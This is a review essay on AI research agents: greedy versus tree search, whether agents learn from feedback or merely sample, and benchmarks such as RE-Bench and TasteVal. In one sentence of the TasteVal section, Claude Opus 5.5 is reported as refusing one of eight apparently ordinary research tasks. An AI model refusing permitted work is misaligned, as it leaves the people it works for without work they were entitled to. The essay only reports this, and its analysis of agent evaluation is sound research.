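Zou and colleagues suggest that the two strategies suit different tasks. Greedy search uses its steps well when small edits often help. Suppose 30% of edits help, and their gains are equal and add up. In 100 steps, a greedy agent makes about 30 improvements. An agent that divides its steps equally among three separate branches makes about ten on each, and can submit only one branch.

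If small edits rarely help, greedy search can get stuck. On Karpathy's task, for example, a deeper and narrower model might beat the original, but a greedy agent that makes one change at a time never reaches it if each change alone lowers the score. A tree search can keep the deeper model and later try making it narrower.

To test this explanation, Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into a "dense" half, where agents found large gains close to the starting code, and a "sparse" half. They also built AdaptiveSearch, which starts greedily and switches to up to three branches if the previous 50 steps brought almost no improvement. The table gives average scores for all seven strategies.

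| Strategy | How it chooses trials | All tasks | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy at first, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy search | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Improves the best solution in a tree and sometimes repairs a broken one | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
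| OpenEvolve | Modifies programs from several evolving populations | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas in advance and tests each separately | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances promising branches against neglected ones | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The pattern fits the explanation, since greedy search came first on dense tasks and sixth on sparse ones. But almost all of the gap by which it trailed The AI Scientist v2 on sparse tasks came from two of them. One was classifying digits with misleading colours, where results varied widely between runs, and the other was learning useful features from unlabeled images. On the other seven sparse tasks, the two strategies had almost identical averages.

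The division into halves also came from the runs themselves, so nobody could have used it to choose a strategy beforehand. AdaptiveSearch avoids this problem in timing its switch, which depends only on its own recent progress. After the switch, however, it uses a measure of how far the search has moved, which Zou and colleagues scaled for each task with data from the original 324 runs. They call AdaptiveSearch's success preliminary support, which seems right because a convincing test would use new tasks.

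### Which habits went with success?

Zou and colleagues also compared scores with 12 measures of how each run unfolded. Scores correlated most strongly with the best validation score so far, averaged over the 100 steps. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The two measures are partly linked by definition, because a run that ends with a high score usually had a high score for some time before that.

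Runs that beat the starting program sooner tended to get higher final scores (a correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final score). Differences between tasks may explain part of this, because an easy task gives most agents both an early improvement and a large final one. The correlation was −0.44 on dense tasks but disappeared on sparse ones, where runs with higher final scores tended to make a larger share of their improvement in the second half of the run (a correlation of 0.24). This is some support for persistence on hard tasks, though the correlation is partly a result of how the measures are defined, since a late gain raises both the share and the final score.

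Zou and colleagues report two weaker associations. Successful runs tended to move further from the starting code (correlation 0.12) and explore in fewer directions (−0.14). The researchers measured both by converting each version of the code into a list of numbers that reflects how data moves through the program, then comparing the lists. The correlation for distance fell to 0.04 within the dense tasks and 0.03 within the sparse ones, so it probably reflects differences between the two groups of tasks. The correlation for direction also weakened, to −0.12 and −0.07. With 12 measures, a couple of small correlations could easily arise by chance.

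The number of tokens agents used for reasoning, writing code and keeping notes had no relationship with their score (−0.005). Every agent had 100 steps, so this doesn't show whether more trials would have helped.

### Are diverse ideas a bottleneck?

One of the 12 measures counts how many distinct kinds of solution an agent tried, relative to its number of valid steps. Its correlation with the score was 0.01. This seems to contradict *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that a lack of diverse ideas is a major bottleneck. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (November 2026), a paper on how agents propose research, still cites that result as evidence that diversity predicts performance.

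Audran-Reiss and colleagues analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent in their study begins by drafting up to five solutions. They recorded the type of model that each draft proposed, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images, and measured diversity by the entropy of these types,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of drafts that use type i. If every draft uses the same type, H is 0. If the drafts are divided equally among four types, H is 2.

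Agents with more diverse drafts won more medals, which MLE-bench awards for scores that would have ranked high enough in the original competition. But the agents fell into two clusters, with those built on stronger language models using about 3.5 types of model in their first five drafts and those built on weaker ones using about 2.8. The correlation could therefore reflect general ability.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They changed the prompt to ask for similar ideas instead of different ones. The share of runs that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one harness and 8.4 in another. This is better evidence than a correlation because the same model did worse when the prompt changed.

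About half of the fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form, such as turning "1984" into words. The agents with the new prompt kept trying to use T5, a language model they couldn't get working in time. The agents with the original prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods and were more likely to submit something. Diversity helped here because it gave agents other options when they couldn't carry out a plan.

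The prompt change also removed an instruction to start with a very simple solution and try more complex ones later. An agent that starts simple is more likely to have a working program to submit, even if its later ideas are all alike. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that the change may have had side effects and suggest using separate models to propose ideas and to implement them.

The two studies are compatible. Agents in FML-bench start with working code, so they have less need to try varied ideas to avoid ending up with nothing to submit, and GPT-5.4 writes much better code than DeepSeek R1. The studies also measure diversity differently. Zou and colleagues grouped similar versions of the code over a whole run, while Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at the models that agents initially planned to use. An agent that considered five very different plans, then chose one and spent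 95 steps refining it, would score high on diversity in MLE-bench and low in FML-bench.

The experiment also only reduced diversity below its usual level, so it doesn't show that asking today's agents for more variety than they already produce would improve their results. It does show that repeating similar ideas can hurt an agent that often fails to implement them. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that as agents get better at coding, the benefit of diversity will shift from avoiding failed implementations to searching more efficiently, but their experiment could not test this.

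### What the agent sees between trials

Even with the same search strategy, results depend on what the agent can change and what feedback it gets. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*. In two Kaggle competitions, the agent started with either a single function to fill in or several smaller ones. In the competition to predict house prices, the best of five runs with a single function beat 75.6% of human submissions, compared with 54.6% for several functions. In the other, about passengers on a fictional spaceship, starting with several functions worked better, beating 86.6% of submissions compared with 72.7% for a single function.

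The difference in the spaceship result is smaller than it looks. The two designs averaged 79.65% and 79.69% accuracy over the five runs. When thousands of people have submitted similar solutions, a tiny difference in accuracy can move an entry far up the ranking, and the best of five runs depends partly on luck.

Nie and colleagues also had a language model improve programs that play Atari video games. The model revised the program after every move in one version and after a longer stretch of play in the other. Longer stretches worked better in four games, including Space Invaders, where a shot takes time to hit its target. Revising after every move worked better in the other four, including Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road.

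In a third experiment, each revision of a prompt for answering hard reasoning questions used a batch of one, three or five examples, and the number of revisions was the same for every batch size. Larger batches often led to faster progress early on, but that progress could then level off. Progress with smaller batches was more erratic but sometimes continued for longer. The best batch size differed between tasks, so a benchmark that uses the same batch size for every task may help agents on some tasks and hold them back on others, even when every agent gets the same number of iterations.

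## Do agents learn from their trials or only sample?

Suppose an agent solves a task 10% of the time and remembers nothing between attempts. It has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, by the formula for independent runs, $1-(1-p)^k$. A chart of this chance against the number of attempts would climb from 10% to 65%, much as it might for an agent that learned from its failures.

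After nine failures, the forgetful agent still has a 10% chance on its tenth attempt, while the one that learns should have a better chance. Averages over many tasks can hide this improvement, because most of the tasks still unsolved after nine attempts are hard ones. The success rate on the next attempt can therefore fall even if the agent is learning.

*Seq@K* (2026) proposes a score for whether a model solves a task within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The more common Pass@K uses independent attempts. The two scores can rank models differently, so the model that does best with ten separate attempts may be the wrong choice for an agent that revises its work. Some revisions ignored the feedback, and others broke requirements that the previous attempt had met.

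A good score with feedback also doesn't show what the feedback contributed. *When Does Feedback Help?* (2026) examines programs that choose electrical experiments on cells. Such a program can score well by repeating one good experiment, regardless of the results. The paper therefore evaluates separately whether feedback changes what the program does, whether it improves the outcome, and whether a simpler way of adapting would have worked as well.

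### How fast does pure sampling improve?

To tell learning from luck, it helps to know how quickly luck alone improves results. Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, worked this out for two sides that make independent attempts at the same task. Side a makes $k_a$ attempts, side b makes $k_b$, and whoever has the single best attempt wins. If all the scores come from the same distribution and no two are equal, each of the $k_a + k_b$ attempts is equally likely to be the best. Side a therefore wins with probability

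$$\frac{k_a}{k_a+k_b}.$$

With 30 attempts against 10, it wins 75% of the time.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, turn win rates like this into a single scale. The Bradley–Terry model behind them gives each side a strength θ and sets the probability that a beats b at

$$\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a}+e^{\theta_b}}.$$

The two formulas agree if $\theta = \log k + c$, where c is any constant. Under pure sampling, a side's rating therefore rises by the same amount each time it doubles its attempts, about 120 points on the usual chess scale. Mang and colleagues use this straight line in $\log k$ as a reference. An agent whose rating rises faster than the line gets more from its time than it would from independent attempts, while one whose rating rises more slowly might do better to start over.

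The method uses only the order of the scores, which helps on open-ended tasks where equal gains aren't equally hard. In some packing problems, for example, raising the score from 1 to 2 can be trivial while raising it from 2.35 to 2.36 is very difficult.

Mang and colleagues applied the method to a two-week programming contest that the website AtCoder ran in 2022. Contestants wrote programs that start with dots on a grid and repeatedly add a dot at the fourth corner of a rectangle. Dots farther from the centre earn more points. Nobody knows the best possible score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour runs, in which they could submit solutions, see the scores and revise. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed the same session. The researchers compared these runs with the records of the top 10 and top 50 human contestants, who competed before modern coding agents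 were widely available.

The agents' ratings rose quickly for a few hours but flattened within the 24 hours, by then rising more slowly than the line for pure sampling. The top humans' ratings rose more slowly at first but kept rising over the two weeks, eventually faster than the line, and passed the agents' ratings by a large margin. Mang and colleagues conclude that people adapt much better than the agents over long periods.

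That may be true, but choosing the humans by their final standings makes their late improvement look more like learning than it should. If a thousand contestants submitted random solutions for two weeks and learned nothing, the top ten would be people who each had one exceptionally lucky attempt, and about half of them would have had it in the second week. Suppose one top-ten contestant's final score is compared with another's score after one week. The final score wins about half the time if the other contestant has already had the lucky attempt, and nearly always if not, so it wins about 75% of these comparisons overall. The reference line predicts 67% for a doubling of attempts, so luck alone would put this group above it.

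Because of selection, the study also compared exceptional people with ordinary runs of a model. It covers a single contest, and newer models have since replaced both models it tested. A flat curve also doesn't show that an agent never learned. If an agent learns most of what it can in three hours, its score will rise steeply and then level off, while an agent that samples at random will keep finding occasional improvements.

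### Long attempts and many short ones

An earlier comparison with humans, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), gave agents credit for sampling, because an agent could divide its total time among several attempts and keep the best score (best-of-k). It compared models from 2024 with 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine-learning tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent, although that figure combines different people's attempts.

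The agents' results looked a lot like sampling. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but that the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very good one. On a task to speed up a program for graphics chips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview beat all nine experts who tried it.

The researchers expected the agents to stop improving as they made more attempts. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that when they collected more data, the best score kept rising with the number of attempts. A single long attempt typically leveled off, but a simple harness could get around this by running many short independent attempts in sequence and keeping the best. The agents can see their scores on these tasks, so the harness could use those scores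 to pick the best attempt.

An agent with this harness could keep raising its score for days without carrying anything over from one attempt to the next. A user who only wants a faster program may not care. But the agent's score at hour 50 would be poor evidence that it could handle a project where later work depends on earlier findings, or where there is no reliable score to identify the best attempt.

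### Sampling against evolution

Code evolution is meant to do better than this by building on earlier results. The system picks existing programs, favoring those with high scores, and a language model rewrites them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

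The simpler method was independent sampling. The other, sequential sampling, had the model write a batch of programs, then showed it a random selection of those that ran successfully before it wrote the next batch. Neither method favoured programs with high scores.

All three methods reached the same result on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling won on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling also beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two. Seeing earlier programs seems to help a little, perhaps because the model can extend them. Because those programs are chosen at random, they give it little information about which ideas work best.

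The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, due to cost, and sometimes with cheaper models than the simple methods used. More elaborate search may also do better with a larger budget. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement of 402 and both simple methods found 438. Google's AlphaEvolve, which probably had far more money and expert guidance, had found 593.

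Expert knowledge helped ShinkaEvolve with circle packing. It reached the best previously reported result in all three runs when its prompt included hints about the problem, and in one of three runs without them.

The most striking gain came from changing a problem. Search had improved the known result for an inequality about functions from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and all three methods reached that figure. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This further improvement was roughly twenty times as large as the one from search alone. People did the rewriting, and the systems they tested had no way to do it themselves.

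### What happens without feedback?

A more direct way to test for learning is to keep the agent and the task the same and change only the feedback. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this with six models on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, they found out after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, got a partial score. In the other, they found out only that the answer had been saved. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was good enough.

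| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On every benchmark except Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting without feedback produced at least two-thirds of the gain. The scoring contributed to this by crediting a good answer even if the model later abandoned it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

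Even on Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback had a large effect, it may have helped mainly by keeping the model sampling, not by teaching it much about the question. A message that an answer is wrong can prompt the model to try another. Without that message, a confident model may keep submitting the same wrong answer, and the researchers ended a run after three equivalent submissions in a row.

Experiments in biology give an agent more to learn from. In several, the agent chooses which genes to switch off or otherwise alter to find "hits", the genes that affect some trait of a cell. Researchers have already tested thousands of genes and stored the results, so they can replay the experiment and control what the agent sees.

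Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had agents test 128 genes in each of five rounds, on each of five datasets. In the control runs, they shuffled the results so the agent saw real measurements attached to the wrong genes. Shuffling did not clearly hurt performance. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 53 hits per dataset with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones.

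The true results did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues applied two standard statistical methods to the numerical representations of genes inside two small open language models. On nearly every dataset, at least one of the methods found more hits than an agent built on the same language model, in one case 148 compared with 39. But these small models are a poor test of whether agents learn from their trials. On four of the datasets, choosing genes at random would find about 33 hits, and the agent built on Llama 3.1 8B found between 23 and 44, so it had little useful knowledge to begin with, let alone an ability to improve on it.

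Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a newer model. In each of ten rounds, their agent chose 100 genes from a library of about 8,000, looking for hits, which were genes that changed a given feature of the cell's appearance. They repeated this ten times for each of ten features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.3 hits on average with true feedback, compared with 20.4 without feedback and 18.4 with shuffled feedback. Random choice yielded 11.0.

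The records show that the agent improved by following up on its hits. When one gene was a hit, the agent tested the other genes whose proteins work with that gene's protein. The harness did some of the pattern-finding for the model by listing the most common opening letters in the names of the hits, since related genes often have similar names.

Sonnet 4.5 gained very little from feedback in the same harness, finding 21.8 hits with it and 20.1 without. With feedback, about 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the library, and the harness replaced them with random ones. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 9%. The older model may have interpreted the results sensibly but failed to act on them. Wainrib and colleagues caution that the models differ in other ways too, so the invalid proposals may not explain the whole difference.

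Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, tested agents on 20 varied gene-screening experiments. They removed the hit labels instead of shuffling them, but still showed the agent which genes it had already tried. Their score is the number of hits relative to random choice. Without labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 4.71 to 4.38, and the open model GLM-5.1's fell from 4.00 to 3.65. Every language model they tested this way did worse without the labels, so the models were using the feedback. But the models kept about nine-tenths of their advantage over random choice, so most of that advantage came from what they already knew about biology.

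In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro choose settings for adapting neural operators, networks that learn to predict how a physical system changes. Each run had 20 trials. The model's first choice, before it saw any scores, typically beat about 92% of random choices. The researchers later swapped the scores among past trials and asked the model for its next proposal again. The proposal changed in all 18 runs they tested, typically by about as much as switching one of 12 settings to a different option. Rewriting the same scores in scientific notation had no comparable effect. The model was therefore responding to the scores, but Chan and Mora Jimenez say this doesn't show that its response was rational or improved the final result.

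Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, looked at final results instead. Claude Opus 5 managed a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. In each of six rounds, Claude could revise how the program learned and how it chose the next 96 protein variants to measure. Across 36 datasets, these repeated revisions did not detectably beat a single recommendation made in the first round. They scored 0.011 lower on the study's measure of how well the program ranked unseen variants (95% interval from 0.028 lower to 0.007 higher). A large benefit from repeated revision is therefore unlikely in this set-up, but Zeng and Luo could not show that the two approaches were equally good. Giving Claude a detailed report on the program's errors also worked no better than giving it one number.

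### Why do these experiments disagree?

| Study | Model | Task | Comparison | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small open models | Choose genes to test | Shuffled results | No clear benefit |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Choose genes to test | No results, and shuffled results for 4.6 | Large benefit for 4.6, none detected for 4.5 |
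| Edwards and colleagues | Several recent models | Choose genes to test | Results removed | Modest benefit |
| Chan and Mora Jimenez | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Choose training settings | Scores swapped among past trials | Changed the next choice |
| Zeng and Luo | Claude Opus 5 | Revise a protein predictor and choose measurements | One recommendation at the start | No benefit detected |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Wainrib and colleagues provide the best evidence for this because they tested two models in the same harness. Their result suggests that Gupta and colleagues' earlier finding may not apply to current agents, though it could still be correct for the models used in that experiment.

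The task matters at least as much. Sonnet 4.6 found 26 more hits with feedback than without it on one cell feature, but only 1.5 more on another. Feedback helps most when a hit points to other genes worth testing, which happens when related genes have similar effects. In the protein study, instructions that were sensible at the start may have remained so throughout. The predictor was also retrained on each new batch of measurements in both conditions, so the comparison measures only the added effect of Opus's further revisions.

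The comparisons also measure different things. Removing the results shows how much they help, while shuffling them also gives the agent false leads. On three of the harder features in Wainrib and colleagues' study, shuffled feedback reduced the number of hits by 30–40% compared with no feedback. If a study compares true results only with shuffled ones, part of the apparent benefit may reflect harm from the shuffling. An agent that ignores its feedback will do equally well with true or shuffled results, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

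Whether a language model adapts better than a simpler method is less clear. Wainrib and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 easily beat a standard statistical method, but they describe that method as deliberately conservative. Edwards and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,349 earlier gene screens to choose the next genes from the results so far. It scored slightly higher than Gemini (4.83 versus 4.71) and gained much more from feedback. The best combination, which scored 5.67, used a language model to choose genes for the first three rounds, when there were few results to learn from, and the small network for the other seven.

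### Do agents ignore their own evidence?

Researchers can also check whether an agent learns from results by reading its written reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues reported in April 2026 on more than 25,000 runs by three models in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit were connected. The models did well on the simpler procedures, but the best combination of model and harness scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two chemistry tasks.

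The finding that attracted most attention was that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, where a trace is the record of one run. The figure comes from a sample of 626 traces, not all 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the three models under study, labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then drew links between them. A trace showed "evidence non-uptake" if the agent collected evidence but never used it, which in practice meant that the evidence had no link to a later step.

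On this definition, one unused result appears to be enough to count the whole trace. If an agent uses 95% of its results and receives 22 in a run, the chance that it leaves at least one unused is $1-0.95^{22}$, or about 68%. The reported figure could therefore come from agents that ignore most of their evidence or very little of it.

The labelling rules also counted every tool message as evidence. That would include messages the agent has no reason to mention again, such as a list of available reagents or a confirmation that it had copied a file. Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to omit any link it was unsure about, and it read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could miss evidence that the agent used without saying so or used much later.

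The differences between models and tasks suggest that this affected the results. The rate was 81% for Sonnet 4.5, 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Sonnet was the strongest of the three and also tended to make the most tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave a message unused. The rate was higher on tasks with a set procedure (82%) than on tasks where the agent had to test hypotheses (60%). One would expect the opposite if the measure mainly captured poor scientific reasoning.

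Three experts checked the labels in 25 of the traces and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.067, because they accepted nearly all the labels and so would have agreed almost as often by chance. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version that treats chance agreement as 50%, which gives 0.853. The experts seem to have found few errors, but they apparently judged only the labels and links that Sonnet had produced. Their check may therefore have overlooked links that Sonnet missed, which matters because the 68% depends on links being absent.

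The paper's figures also conflict with each other. Its appendix gives the rate of unused evidence as 88% for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, instead of 81% and 77%. The figures for how often agents revised a hypothesis after evidence against it differ much more. The main text reports 26% of traces overall, and a table gives 41% for Sonnet and 21% for GPT-4o, but the appendix text gives 4% and 1%. The numbers may come from different rounds of labelling. Even the 26% is hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise.

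Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that better harnesses won't fix these problems. In their statistical model of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the harness for 1.5%. But they compared only two harnesses, both of which had the agent call tools in a simple loop, so there was little difference between them that could explain variation in success.

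In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the labels, the researchers replayed part of an old run and let the agent continue from there. On the harder chemistry tasks, the first steps of a successful run gave little or no help, and agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. When they received most of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less. They rarely recovered from a bad start, although they could still see the results that should have made them doubt it. Some of the drop may have occurred because the replayed steps in the ion task also used up part of a limited sample.

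These results are better evidence than the 68% figure that agents learn little from their trials, but they come from older models. Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, gained almost nothing from feedback in Wainrib and colleagues' gene experiments, while its successor gained a great deal.

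## Can good judgement replace trials?

An agent that learns little from each trial can still do well if it chooses its trials well. On this view, a better researcher needs fewer experiments to reach the same result, because they can predict which ideas will probably fail and which results would teach them nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their October 2026 benchmark, TasteVal, to measure this experimental taste. Their broader idea of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, which TasteVal doesn't test because it gives everyone the same ones.

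### Forty hours on one chip

Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in training data, but they published one task they decided not to use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's prediction error, averaged over the nine languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages. The researcher also has to decide how to remove menus, spam and machine translations.

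The model under test only describes experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Monitoring models reject descriptions so vague that they leave research decisions to the coding agent. They also reject reports that contain advice or hidden test scores. The model under test reads the report and designs the next experiment. The run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. The tested model's thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours.

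Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to set the baseline. The experts used the same coding agent and budgets, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The comparison is demanding because a model's typical run has to match the best of about three people.

To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker run's final score and measure how long the stronger run took to reach it. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finished its 40 hours at a score the expert had passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

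The experiments run one at a time over the 40 hours, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the score in half the time on the same chip. A laboratory wouldn't necessarily get the same result in the same time with half as many chips, because experiments run side by side can't build on one another. In the earlier cut-off puzzle, asking all ten questions at once would still leave about 93 of the 1,024 positions.

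### Faster than the experts, and slightly better

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The table shows some of the results. Final performance is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final performance | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
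| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. It refused to work on one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly salary.

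The last column shows that Opus 5.5 proposed half as many experiments as the experts, but this is weak evidence that judgement replaced trials. The number of experiments is a poor guide to the number of trials, because Fable 5.1 often packed several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The instructions also told models to use the whole budget, and Opus 5.5 ran experiments for 40 hours, although it reached the experts' final scores sooner.

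Comparing different amounts of reasoning is more informative. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so more thinking got it to the same scores with less computation. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it produce at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It began writing down numerical predictions before seeing results and listing conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. On the six tasks where they compared the two versions, this requirement cost 53% more and made the model 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval for the efficiency estimate (0.86–2.18) includes no gain.

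Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the separate coding agent held models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs within the same budget, with no detectable benefit.

Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7–5.0), while final performance has doubled only every 14.6 months. The rates can differ this much because scores tend to level off during a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.90 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that is 0.05 ahead at every point reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2 even though its final score is only 5% higher. A model that is 0.10 ahead reaches 1.00 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4.

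When curves are this flat, small gains in quality produce large gains in efficiency. That may explain why the efficiency trend sped up in December 2025 while final performance showed no clear change of pace. The efficiency trend matters to a laboratory that is short of computing time, and forecasters have already used it in their forecasts. But the trend in final performance is more relevant to someone who wants better results than experts can get.

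### Noise, missing scores and new ideas

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs. Later they ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

In the imagined run on Karpathy's task, the agent kept a change because the score fell from 1.000 to 0.992. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in eight, even if the change had no effect. An agent that never repeats a run can't know how much identical runs vary, and over a hundred trials it would keep a fair number of useless changes.

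Repeating runs uses up computation, which counted against the experts under TasteVal's scoring. Fable 5.1 skipped the repeats, and its average was above the expert baseline. Perhaps repeating runs didn't help enough on these tasks to justify the extra computation, or perhaps Fable's other strengths outweighed the mistakes it made by not repeating them. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, low-noise scoring, and repeating runs would probably help more where results are noisier.

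Ordinary research also rarely comes with such a reliable score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring program and the validation data, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower multipliers don't show how the models would compare with experts who couldn't.

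Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed was in the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding what to measure is part of a researcher's judgement, but the standard version of TasteVal doesn't require it.

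To see whether the models' ideas were new, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. These were tuning an existing recipe, combining published components, changing the structure of a component, and inventing a component absent from the literature. None of the 540 submissions contained an invented component, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs.

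The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too short for an invented method to improve results, or the tasks may not need invention. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about whether models can recognise a good idea that nobody has tried.

### Knowing the answer before the experiment

A researcher who could predict every result would need no experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how close models are to this with 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. The model had to predict each experiment's validation score from the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments in the run with their scores. They divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next in that run.

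Predicting that an experiment will repeat the run's last score gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will repeat the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because identical experiments give different results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and put this noise floor at 0.211 or higher. The best models had closed about half the gap between the last-score error and the floor, which puts their error at roughly 0.41. They can therefore predict a good deal about an experiment's result, but running it still adds much information.

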